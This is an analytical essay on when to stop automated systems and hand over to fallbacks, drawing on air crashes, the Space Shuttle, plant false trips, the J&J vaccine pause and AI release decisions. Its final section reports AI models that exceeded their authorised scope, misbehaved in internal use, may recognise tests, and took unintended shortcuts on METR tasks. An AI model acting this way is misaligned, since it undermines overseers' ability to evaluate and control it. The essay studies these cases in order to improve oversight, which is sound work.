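An aircraft in flight cannot wait safely while people work out which sensor was wrong. If its automatic controls stop because their sensors disagree, something else has to fly it within seconds, so deciding to stop them also means deciding to hand control to a fallback.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the chain of events began with a brief disagreement between airspeed readings. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust control. The flight controls switched from *normal law*, in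 which computers prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft, to *alternate law*, which keeps only some of normal law's protections.

It made sense for the autopilot to disconnect, because it could not fly safely on false speeds. But the copilot who took over pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and slowed. The left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. By then the stall warning was sounding, and the copilot was still pulling the nose up. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

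BEA found that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it and never recognised the stall. The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours, and his recent simulator training had included an exercise with unreliable airspeed. He left the cockpit about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected and returned about a minute and a half afterwards.

The stall warning also misled the crew. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the recorded speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the copilot later pushed the nose down, as he needed to, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned. If a check gives no warning when it loses its data, operators can't tell that failure from a pass. Designers can avoid this by adding a separate signal for "no valid reading".

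### When is handing over safer?

When a fallback takes over, it can cause the same kind of accident as the main system, which simplifies the expected-cost rule. Let *p* be the probability that the main system will cause an accident if it stays in control, given all the verdicts so far, and let *q* be the probability that the fallback will cause one if it takes over. If the two accidents would be equally bad, handing over is safer when

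p > q

Suppose that, in the running example, an unsafe system always causes an accident if it stays in control and a safe one never does. The number of objections needed to justify a handover then depends on how good the fallback is.

| Chance that the fallback causes an accident | Objections needed out of three |
|---|---|
| Below 0.002% | None (the fallback should be the main system) |
| 0.002% to 0.4% | One |
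| 0.4% to 41% | Two |
| 41% to 99.2% | Three |

A more reliable fallback makes each handover safer and lets the operator act on weaker evidence. With a fallback that fails 1% of the time, the two-objection rule leads to about 8.3 accidents per 10,000 systems and the one-objection rule to 16.2. If the fallback fails only 0.1% of the time, these figures fall to 5.9 and 1.8, so the operator should switch to the one-objection rule.

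The operator has to estimate *q* for the conditions in which handovers happen. For an airline, this means estimating how often pilots fly safely in cloud at high altitude, seconds after losing their airspeed readings, which may differ from their almost perfect record overall. The operator can't get that rate from accident reports, because they leave out most of the handovers that went well. MiGFlug's *A Sensor Failure Stripped an A320's Stall Protection* (2026) describes a British Airways flight on 6 July 2026 that switched to alternate law after an air data fault. The crew received two stall warnings and declared an emergency, but landed safely. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch has opened an investigation.

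### Two frozen sensors that agreed

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, because two faulty sensors agreed with each other. It was on a check flight before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. BEA's *Information Sheet I* reports that all seven people on board died.

The A320 has three sensors that measure its *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle gets too steep, the aircraft stalls. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors. *Hands across the sea*, by two BEA investigators (David and Sartorius, 2011), explains that water entered two of the sensors and froze during the cruise. These two sensors stuck at almost the same angle, with readings of 4.2 and 3.8 degrees (extracts from the final report in Albright, 2016). The monitoring system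 did not warn the crew.

The crew then slowed down to demonstrate that the computers would prevent a stall. Airbus specifies about 14,000 feet for this check, but the crew did it at about 3,000 feet. The frozen sensors had disabled the protection. The third sensor still worked, and the stall warning sounded at 99 knots.

The handover to the pilot made recovery harder. As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. Ten seconds after the stall warning began, the controls switched to *direct law*, which has no automatic trim, so the stabiliser stayed there. The captain applied full thrust, which also pushed the nose up, and did not turn the manual trim wheel. The aircraft pitched up to 57 degrees, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

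One check had detected the problem by comparing two computers' figures for the aircraft's weight. One computer estimated the weight from the angle of attack, and the other calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The figures differed, which triggered a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it. Comparing figures based on different data is the usual defence against common-cause failures.

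BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, describes how the computers handled the correct sensor in a similar fault on an A321 in 2014. The computers reject any sensor that differs too much from the average of all three. Unless they have rejected sensor 1 or 2, they use only those two in later calculations. If the Perpignan aircraft used the same logic, its third sensor could not have kept the protection working, whether or not the computers rejected it.

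The A321 was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board when angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze. The stall protection acts at a smaller angle as an aircraft speeds up, and that threshold fell below the frozen reading. When the copilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute later, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct. The captain levelled off at about 27,000 feet but had to keep pulling back on the stick to stay there.

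Technicians on the ground first suggested switching off the unit connected to sensor 3, if necessary, because a fault message named that sensor. Switching it off made no difference. After looking at the sensor readings, the technicians suspected that the other two sensors had frozen. The crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, which put the aircraft into alternate law and disabled the faulty protection. The autopilot worked again, and the crew landed safely. Alternate law helped this time because it removed the function causing the danger and kept the rest. The crew also had about 55 minutes to find this solution after the autopilot disconnected, whereas the Perpignan crew had about one minute.

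### Comparing sensors on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim function, MCAS, lowers the nose when the angle of attack is too high. In the original design, MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could trigger it. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reports that 346 people died in two crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor failed just after take-off. BEA thought a bird had probably hit it, according to Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In*.

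The US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the 737 MAX (FAA, 2020) lists reliance on a single sensor as its first safety issue. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors. It ignores their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, which credits the FAA's review.

MCAS can stop when its two sensors disagree, without knowing which one is wrong, provided the aircraft is safe to fly without it. Comparing two sensors roughly doubles the chance of losing MCAS, because a fault in either one shuts it down, but a single faulty sensor can no longer cause it to move the stabiliser. Stopping on disagreement would be wrong for a function that the aircraft can't do without.

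The comparison would not catch two sensors that froze at the same wrong angle, as they did at Perpignan. The redesign also limits what MCAS can do, even when no fault is detected. The original MCAS could lower the nose repeatedly, but the new one can do so only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. AVweb reports that the FAA also required a limit on the total trim it can apply. If both sensors fail together, these limits should leave the pilots with a smaller error to correct.

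Pilots also need to know when a protection has stopped. An alert that the two sensors disagree is now standard, though it previously worked only on aircraft with an optional display. An alert can use a looser limit than the rule that disables a function, because briefly losing an optional function may do little harm, while frequent false alerts distract the crew. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* reports that on the older 737-800, the alert appears only when the sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for at least ten seconds.

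### The Shuttle before and after launch

The right stop rule can change during a single mission. Before the first Shuttle launch, a 40-millisecond mismatch between the backup computer and the primaries was enough to call off the attempt. Jenkins explains in *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle* that in flight, the majority of the primaries overruled any computer that disagreed. Warning lights and messages then advised the crew to switch off the disagreeing computer, since the other computers could not do so themselves.

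The two rules make sense because stopping is much safer before launch than after it. Staying on the ground adds little risk, so even weak evidence of a problem justifies a delay. In flight, stopping all the computers would destroy the vehicle, because the crew could not control it without them. The same reasoning applies to spare equipment. Orr (2000), in *Computer glitch stymies shuttle launch*, reports that NASA delayed a launch of Endeavour because one of its two master events controllers had malfunctioned. These devices control the ignition of the booster rockets and their separation in flight. The Shuttle could fly with one, but if that one failed too, the crew could die. Waiting on the ground let NASA restore the spare, whereas a crew in flight would have had to continue with one controller.

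NASA kept the Shuttle's backup program small so that it could be tested thoroughly. The backup had about 12,000 words of instructions, while the primary software had 500,000. NASA estimated that testing the primary software completely would take 10,000 years. But the backup never took control of a Shuttle in flight. Jenkins reports that NASA dropped a planned test in orbit in 1982, mainly because the schedule was full. The backup's best flight test was on a modified F-8 jet, which used the software for practice landing approaches on eight flights. Even if all eight went perfectly, NASA could only be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 31%. Ground tests added much more evidence.

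A fallback can also create new faults. Garman reports that people in the project still argued about whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable overall, because it made the system more complex.

### Suspending software that people rely on

Switching off software that people rely on can be dangerous. Suppose a hospital uses a program to check 4,000 prescriptions a day for dangerous combinations of drugs. After an update, one of the program's three safety checks shows that it misses some interactions with one blood thinner. If the hospital switches the program off, its pharmacists can check only 1,000 prescriptions a day by hand. The other 3,000 would have to wait or go unchecked, which could harm more patients than the fault would.

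A *partial suspension* stops only the function in doubt. If 200 prescriptions a day include the blood thinner, the pharmacists can check those while the program handles the rest. This works only if the hospital knows which prescriptions the fault affects. If nobody can explain the program's strange behavior, as with the Shuttle's computers before launch, the hospital can't know this. It would then have to suspend more of the program and decide which prescriptions the pharmacists should check first.

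The hospital also has to deal with anything the suspended function leaves behind. At Perpignan, the automatic trim stopped, but the stabiliser stayed where the trim had moved it. A suspended prescription program might leave orders half processed or warnings switched off. Whoever takes over needs a list of what the program was controlling and the state it left each item in.

The hospital could also return to the earlier version, which gives it a fallback with a known record if the fault came with the update. The Shuttle's timing fault came from two changes to the software, made about two years and one year before launch, so returning to the previous release would probably not have removed it. An earlier version may also be unable to read records created by the newer one, or may lack its security fixes. The hospital should test the earlier version on current data, including the prescriptions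 that exposed the fault, before relying on it.

With *restricted functions*, the program keeps running but can do less harm, like the redesigned MCAS. The pharmacy program could still warn about dangerous drug combinations but no longer approve prescriptions automatically. Pharmacists would then have to approve each one, so the hospital needs enough of them to do this properly. If 4,000 prescriptions arrive each day and the pharmacists have time to examine only 1,000, they may approve the rest without looking, and the restriction will achieve little.

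Operators can also restrict a whole fleet while they wait for a permanent repair. A month after the A321 incident, Airbus told pilots to switch off two of the three air data units if the protection wrongly pushed the nose down. European regulators made the procedure mandatory the next day, and the aircraft kept flying. Later, a US rule required airlines to replace certain sensors, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The 737 MAX, in contrast, stayed grounded until regulators approved its redesign. A temporary procedure is reasonable only if the aircraft is safe in the restricted mode and the people carrying it out can recognise the fault and respond in time.

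Software fallbacks need realistic tests. Moving staff to manual checking on a quiet morning, with notice and correct data, is weak evidence of how the fallback would work in a sudden failure on a busy night. The hospital should sometimes test the handover without warning, using a simulated fault and extra staff to protect patients. Confirming a failure rate below 1% would again take about 300 successful tests in a row. Few organisations will run that many full-scale tests, so they have good reason to choose a simple fallback that they can test in parts.

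The rule for suspending new software should change when people can no longer use the alternative, which may be well after the release date. While the old version still runs beside the new one, moving users back is easy, and one check's objection may be enough to suspend the new version. Once the operator has switched off the old version and staff no longer practise the manual procedure, the same objection may justify only a partial suspension. An operator that wants to keep the stricter rule has to keep the old version or the manual procedure ready for use.

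## What do false stops cost?

Safe systems greatly outnumber unsafe ones, so most stops under a strict rule are false. In the running example, the one-objection rule stops 1,398 of the 9,800 safe systems and almost all of the 200 unsafe ones. About seven in eight of its stops are therefore false. The two-objection rule stops 71 safe systems and 194 unsafe ones, so only about one stop in four is false.

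The share of stops that are false depends on how common unsafe systems are as well as on the quality of the checks, so a high share does not mean that the checks are bad. If 10% of candidates were unsafe instead of 2%, 56% of stops under the one-objection rule would be false. If developers improved their systems until only 0.2% were unsafe, the figure would be almost 99% with the same checks. As systems get safer, a larger share of stops will look pointless to the people who handle them.

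The expected-cost rule treats the cost of a false stop as a single number. In practice, that cost includes lost output, the danger of restarting, lost trust in the checks, and the benefits users miss while the system is stopped.

### Lost output

When a reactor stops, a more expensive power plant usually has to replace it. Collison, Gormsen and Schofer (2021), in *Replacement Energy Cost Estimates for Nuclear Power Plants*, simulated US regional power markets with every reactor running and again with one switched off, and took the difference in the market price as the cost of replacing its energy. The NRC's *Replacement Energy Costs* applies their estimates to PJM, a power market in the eastern US, where keeping one reactor off for an extra day in April 2023 would cost about $161,000 to $737,000, depending on the reactor.

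That example is for extending a planned outage in spring, when replacement power is fairly cheap. The annual figures for the same region come to about $410,000 to $1.6 million a day and are probably a better guide to an unplanned trip, which can happen in any season.

Electricity consumers bear these costs. The plant's owner loses sales too, but still pays most of its own costs. According to *Costs in Context* (2024) by NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, the owner must also buy power to meet its contracts, typically for more than it would have earned by generating it.

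An outage can last much longer than a day. NukeWorker's *Hope Creek 1*, an unofficial log for a New Jersey reactor, lists a 13-day outage after a rapid shutdown on 23 February 2026. At the NRC's estimated prices for that year, 13 days would cost consumers in the region between about $4.5 million and $25 million. The log gives no cause, so the shutdown may have been necessary. The outage after a false trip should usually be shorter, because only the faulty channel needs repair, but staff have to confirm that before they restart the reactor.

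Cost figures for process plants tend to come from companies that sell equipment to prevent false trips. In *Avoid Expensive False Trips*, the sensor manufacturer WIKA says that shutting down a hydrocracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels, can cost up to $1 million a day. That is presumably a bad case, not an average.

An operator that knows what a false stop costs can estimate how much a different stop rule would save. In the earlier process-plant example, one-out-of-two voting caused 0.2 false trips a year and two-out-of-three voting about 0.01. If each trip stops production for three days at $1 million a day, adding the third sensor saves about $570,000 a year. At $20,000 a day it saves about $11,000, which may not cover the cost of buying and maintaining the sensor. The operator must also count the extra emergencies that two-out-of-three voting misses. Control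 Global's *Safety excellence cuts costs, boosts profits at Petronas* describes how a change in the oil price can alter this comparison enough to justify switching to two-out-of-three voting.

Some protections cause trips without making the plant safer. Ansari argues in a process hazards conference paper that over-protected plants lose production for no gain in safety, and recommends reviewing protections across a whole plant to find the unnecessary ones.

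### The danger of restarting

A false stop can cause an accident. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list stress on equipment and hazards during restoration among its effects. In later lecture slides, they mention a valve that closes needlessly at the outlet of a production separator, a vessel that separates the oil, gas and water from a well. If the well keeps flowing, the vessel can overfill or build up pressure. Ye adds that after every needless shutdown, people must investigate, then reset and restart the plant, and they can make mistakes at each step.

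Emerson's *Making Refinery Safety a Top Priority* claims that a typical refinery spends less than 10% of its time starting up or shutting down, but that 20% to 30% of its process safety incidents happen then. If so, an incident is at least two to four times as likely per hour during startup or shutdown as during normal running. Emerson sells safety systems, so it has an interest in the figure. The comparison probably overstates the danger of restarting a healthy plant, since some shutdowns happen because something has already gone wrong.

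The danger of restarting a system, like the danger of a handover, limits how strict a stop rule can usefully be. In the running example, one objection out of three is not enough to justify a stop if stopping and restarting the system causes an equally bad accident more than 0.4% of the time.

### Lost trust in the checks

Ye warns that staff who see many false stops may bypass the protection, and Lundteigen and Rausand list loss of confidence among the effects of false trips. In the running example, staff could lose confidence quickly under the one-objection rule. An operator who sees ten stops has about a one-in-four chance of finding that all ten were false, compared with about two in a million under the two-objection rule.

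Even rare bypassing can cancel the benefit of a strict rule. If staff ignore the one-objection rule 2.7% of the time (about ten days a year for equipment that runs all year) and let every system through when they do, its miss rate rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, the same as if they always followed the two-objection rule. The operator would then have about 20 times as many false stops as under the two-objection rule, with no extra safety.

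Neither Ye nor Lundteigen and Rausand measure how often staff bypass protections because of false trips, so the size of this effect is uncertain. An operator can measure it locally by recording how long each protection is out of service, who authorised the bypass and why. Without those records, the operator can't tell whether staff are following the rule used to calculate the miss rate.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

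On 13 April 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. CDC and FDA (2021) cited six cases of a rare and severe type of blood clot among recipients of more than 6.8 million doses.

The pause lasted ten days. By 21 April, doctors had confirmed 15 cases in about 8 million doses, and three of the patients had died (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*). The committee, which advises the CDC, then voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, and the FDA added a warning. According to the CDC's models, using the vaccine for six months at half the earlier rate would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths from COVID-19, while about 26 people would develop clots.

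If those benefits were spread evenly over the six months, a ten-day pause in using the vaccine would lead to about 32 to 79 more deaths at that rate, or twice as many at the full earlier rate. The pause would also prevent one to three clotting cases. The estimates of deaths are probably too high, because many people could wait or take another vaccine.

Whether the pause was a false stop depends on what the regulators were certifying, as with the first Shuttle launch. The danger was real. In December 2021, FDA told healthcare providers that the evidence supported a causal link, and by March 2022 it had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths. CIDRAP's *FDA limits J&J COVID vaccine as dose shortage looms* reports that the agency later restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another, after 18 million had received it. The pause was correct if the regulators were certifying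 that the vaccine had no serious side effects, but the committee's own analysis implies that it was a false stop if they were certifying that the benefits outweighed the risks for adults in April 2021.

Critics feared the pause would also put people off vaccination in general. MacNeil and colleagues cite surveys in which willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% to 19% within days. People also misjudged the danger. In a survey of 557 unvaccinated adults summarised by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 58% guessed there had been at least 100 cases, after reading official material that mentioned "a small number of reports".

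*The Disastrous J&J Pause* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, blames the pause for the fall in US vaccination rates that followed. It points out that rates began to fall in every age group at the same time, although some groups were already far more vaccinated than others. If the country had been running out of willing people, the groups should have slowed at different times.

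*Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022), a Stanford undergraduate thesis, estimates that the pause led to 11 million fewer Americans being vaccinated by mid-June, which could have caused up to 500 extra deaths. Uptake of every manufacturer's vaccine fell, so supply problems at Johnson & Johnson can't explain the whole decline. But the estimate depends on the model's assumption about how fast vaccination would have slowed without the pause.

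Surveys mostly suggest otherwise. *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* (COVID States Project, 2021), based partly on interviews with the same people before and after the pause, concludes that major negative effects on attitudes were very unlikely. The project's follow-up, *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause*, attributes the slowdown to a shortage of people enthusiastic about vaccination. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used Census Bureau surveys and found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy among adults, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety. The data ended 13 days after the pause began, too soon to show a slow effect.

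Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, surveyed about 56,000 unvaccinated adults. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. They conclude that the pause had a small net effect on acceptance. But this share rises when willing people get vaccinated and leave the group, even if nobody changes their mind. It would also level off if willing people stopped coming forward, so the flat trend is weak evidence that the pause did no harm.

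In Salmon and colleagues' second survey, 43% of unvaccinated people said, when asked directly, that information about the pause made them less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines. The figure was 64% among those who distrusted the CDC and 22% among those who trusted it. These answers describe intentions, and some of these respondents may never have planned to get vaccinated.

Some European countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 over similar clots and others did not, which allows a comparison based on actual vaccinations. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused with nine that did not. First-dose uptake of all COVID-19 vaccines fell by about 0.5 percentage points in the countries that paused, relative to the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

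But the European result doesn't rule out a substantial effect. The reported significance level implies a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, and Kohler's 11 million people are only about 4% of American adults, which is smaller than that margin. People in the countries that kept using the vaccine had also heard about the pauses elsewhere, which could hide part of the effect. Together, the studies make a collapse in public confidence unlikely, but they could easily have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

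The harm from the pause also depended on whether other vaccines were available. Absolutely Maybe's *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, a blog review of 12 studies, finds little overall effect on vaccination in Europe and the US. South Africa, which was vaccinating health workers, had no other vaccine to offer them. Its pause delayed the programme by two weeks, just as a large wave of infections was beginning.

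### The case for tolerating false stops

A false stop is usually easier to notice and correct than a miss. When a reactor is off or a clinic cancels appointments, people press for an explanation. An unsafe system can run for years before anyone connects it with the harm it causes. The operator can restart a system it stopped by mistake, but can't undo a fatal accident. Prifti and colleagues made the same argument for letting one validator block a piece of software.

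Stops can also produce information. During the vaccine pause, confirmed cases rose from six to 15, and the CDC warned doctors not to give these patients heparin, a common treatment for clots. Absolutely Maybe suggests that pressure to end the pauses may have made regulators find answers faster. But a warning to doctors does not require a pause, and Marginal Revolution argues that a bulletin would have been enough.

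A pause may even increase trust. About 34% of respondents to Salmon and colleagues' second survey said information about the pause increased their trust in vaccine safety monitoring, and 40% said it made no difference. Jain and Lorgelly conclude that regulators should be cautious about abandoning their usual safety procedures just to protect public confidence.

Investigating a false stop can also improve the checks. Suppose one check wrongly objects to 20% of safe systems. Under the one-objection rule, repairing it so that it wrongly objects to only 5% avoids about 1,330 false stops in the next 10,000 candidates. An operator who restarts each system without finding out why it stopped doesn't get this benefit.

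The argument for tolerating false stops is weaker when the people they harm are hard to identify. A death from COVID-19 after a cancelled appointment looks like any other COVID-19 death in the records, so people may never connect it with the pause. Some effects may also outlast the stop. If Kohler is right, vaccination stayed below its expected level for at least nine weeks, although the pause lasted only ten days.

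### Reducing the cost without loosening the rule

Ending false stops sooner reduces the service lost to each one. If every false stop in the running example lasts ten days, safe systems lose about 14,000 days of service under the one-objection rule. Cutting the average to two days reduces this loss to about 2,800 days. Under the two-objection rule with ten-day stops, safe systems would lose only about 710 days, but 5.4 more unsafe systems would get through.

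A quick confirmatory test can shorten false stops. But if the test can release a system, it becomes part of the stop rule, and any unsafe system it releases counts as a miss. Suppose a fourth independent check, with the same error rates as the others, can clear any system that the one-objection rule stops. It would release about 1,328 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones, raising misses about a hundredfold.

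The confirmatory test therefore has to be much better than the original checks at recognising unsafe systems, even if it clears fewer safe ones. A test that passes half of the safe systems and 1% of the unsafe ones would release 699 safe systems and two unsafe ones, avoiding about 350 false stops for each extra miss. An operator who considers a miss 300 times as bad as a false stop should use this test and keep the one-objection rule, which is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 246 times as bad.

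Industrial plants can sometimes confirm a problem before they stop. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a UK refinery where a high-temperature trip protects a steam system if it loses its cooling spray. Engineers simulated a trip with two setpoints, where crossing the lower one causes a shutdown only after a delay. The delay gives the control system time to recover from a less severe failure, and the simulation showed that the protection remained adequate. PTQ notes that avoiding needless trips matters most where shutdown and start-up take a long time.

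Control Global reports that Petronas may automatically override a one-out-of-two system for up to an hour when a transmitter, rather than the process, appears to be at fault, so that staff can deal with the transmitter. The plant has less protection if it relies on one transmitter during that hour, so the override needs to end automatically even if the repair isn't finished.

Suspending a system only where the objection applies keeps its benefits elsewhere. Of the 15 confirmed clotting cases after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 13 were in women aged 18 to 49. MacNeil and colleagues estimate that a million doses given to women in that age group would prevent six deaths from COVID-19 and cause seven clotting cases. For women aged 50 and over, a million doses would prevent 394 deaths and cause one case. Pausing the vaccine only for younger women would have avoided most of the known danger while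 keeping nearly all of the benefit for older women.

With only six cases at the start, though, regulators could not be confident that other groups were safe. A narrow suspension can also last too long. The CDC estimated that restricting the vaccine to people aged 50 and over for six months would reduce the expected clotting cases from 26 to two, but would prevent only 54 to 257 deaths instead of 586 to 1,435. Some of the people who would have lost access were homeless or housebound, and clinics struggled to reach them for a second dose of another vaccine.

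The operator can also set a limit on how often false stops may occur, as IEC 61511 requires for industrial safety functions. The consultancy Risknowlogy has proposed graded limits in *Spurious Trip Level (STL)*. The operator should set a limit for the whole system as well as for each function. If a plant has 50 independent safety functions and each may cause one false stop every ten years, the plant can have five false stops a year without any function exceeding its limit.

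An operator can meet a budget for false stops by improving the checks instead of loosening the rule. If the operator in the running example wants to keep the one-objection rule but stop no more than 5% of safe systems, each check can wrongly object to at most about 1.7% of them. The operator also needs a limit on how many unsafe systems the checks miss, so that nobody meets the budget by making the checks less sensitive.

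The budget can also help detect a check that has deteriorated. At the usual error rates, the one-objection rule should stop about 14 of every 100 safe systems, and the chance of 25 or more false stops is below 1%. If one check begins to object wrongly to 20% of safe systems, that chance rises to about three in four. Exceeding the budget should lead to an inspection of the checks, but it doesn't justify ignoring the next objection, which may be correct.

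## How is disagreement about an AI model's release handled now?

Engineers set the rule for shutting down a nuclear plant before anyone reads the instruments. Developers of advanced AI models instead decide on each release themselves, using their own tests and whatever outside evaluators tell them. Outside evaluators can object, and increasingly have the right to publish their objections, but the developer made the decision in every case described below.

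### Who decides

Most safety testing still takes place inside the companies. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, and Google DeepMind combines them with specialist teams that try to get past a model's safeguards, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Their results can conflict even when each test works properly, because a model may refuse a harmful request in a single prompt but comply after a long conversation.

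Developers also invite outsiders to test their models. For GPT-5, outside teams examined how long the model could work alone, whether it schemed or deceived, and how well it could help with laboratory work and cyberattacks. OpenAI says such evaluations supplement those it runs under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, takes a similar view of *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. "The safety of our models remains our responsibility," it wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It added that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report findings.

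The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, also leaves the first decision to the developer. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose large-scale risks, with some exceptions. But the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether its model meets them. If the model doesn't, the developer must not go ahead.

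In the United States, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (September 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes it as an agreement to have its safety controls independently assessed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company can keep a promise to be assessed whatever the assessor finds, so someone still has to decide what to do if the findings are bad.

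### Two models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had paused a model designed for long tasks. The model had passed its pre-deployment evaluations but then misbehaved during monitored internal use. In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

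In the July case, the later evidence contradicted several earlier passes. A simple vote would have kept the model running, and so might a calculation that treated the checks as independent. In the running example, a system that has passed three independent checks has odds of about 1 to 42,000 of being unsafe. An objection from a fourth check of the same quality raises them only to about 1 to 2,300. But if the errors of the first three checks instead have a correlation of 0.2, the odds after the objection are about 1 to 114.

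Evaluations before release probably share errors, because they all put the model in artificial situations that it may recognise as tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Monitoring in real use avoids part of that problem. Observed misbehaviour is also stronger evidence than an ordinary objection if the evaluations were supposed to rule it out.

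The July case is also a known failure of OpenAI's evaluations, and OpenAI needs such cases to estimate how often its evaluations fail. One case can't establish a rate, but OpenAI can check which tests should have caught the behaviour and whether they all failed for the same reason.

OpenAI based both decisions on its own evidence. The decisions show that a developer will sometimes hold back a model it wanted to use or sell, but not what OpenAI would do if its own tests were reassuring and only an outsider objected.

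### Three results from one evaluator

A single evaluator can also get conflicting results. METR, a nonprofit, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR obtained three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on a scoring choice, and did not consider the figures robust.

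For example, suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks of a certain length, but in 20 of those 60 it uses a shortcut that the tester did not intend. Its success rate is 60% if the shortcuts count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. If the tester discards those 20 runs, the model succeeds in 40 of the remaining 80, or 50%. Its 50% time horizon is therefore longer than, shorter than, or equal to the length of these tasks, depending on how the tester scores the same runs.

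Evaluators can better handle this kind of disagreement by choosing the scoring rule before the test and also publishing the results under the alternative rules. Adding more evaluators would not settle it, and if they all used the same rule, their agreement would hide the problem. The choice of rule affects the decision only if the results fall on different sides of a safety limit. In that case, the evaluators need to settle what the limit is meant to measure. For example, an unintended shortcut might count as a success in a test of what a model can do, but as a failure in a test of whether it follows instructions.

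### Accepting a conclusion but not the evidence

Anthropic publishes *risk reports*, in which it argues that the risks from its models are acceptably low, and METR has reviewed parts of them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model posed more than a very small risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

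Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest-risk answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 40%. Under the expected-cost rule, a 1% risk justifies stopping only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false stop, while a 40% risk justifies it if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad.

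Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review, then removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The outside review apparently led to a correction here.

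Questioning only the people who saw a danger can remove objections but can't add any. Suppose such conversations lead one objector in five to withdraw, whether or not the objection was right. A check in the running example would then miss 28% of unsafe systems instead of 10%, while its false objections would fall only from 5% to 4%. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could reduce this bias by also questioning some of the employees who saw little danger.

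METR marks each of its disagreements as minor, significant or critical. A critical disagreement is severe enough that METR rejects a key conclusion. It marked none of these as critical, because its own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate the relevant research, and people had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. Without this evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have marked some issues as critical if the answers had been inadequate.

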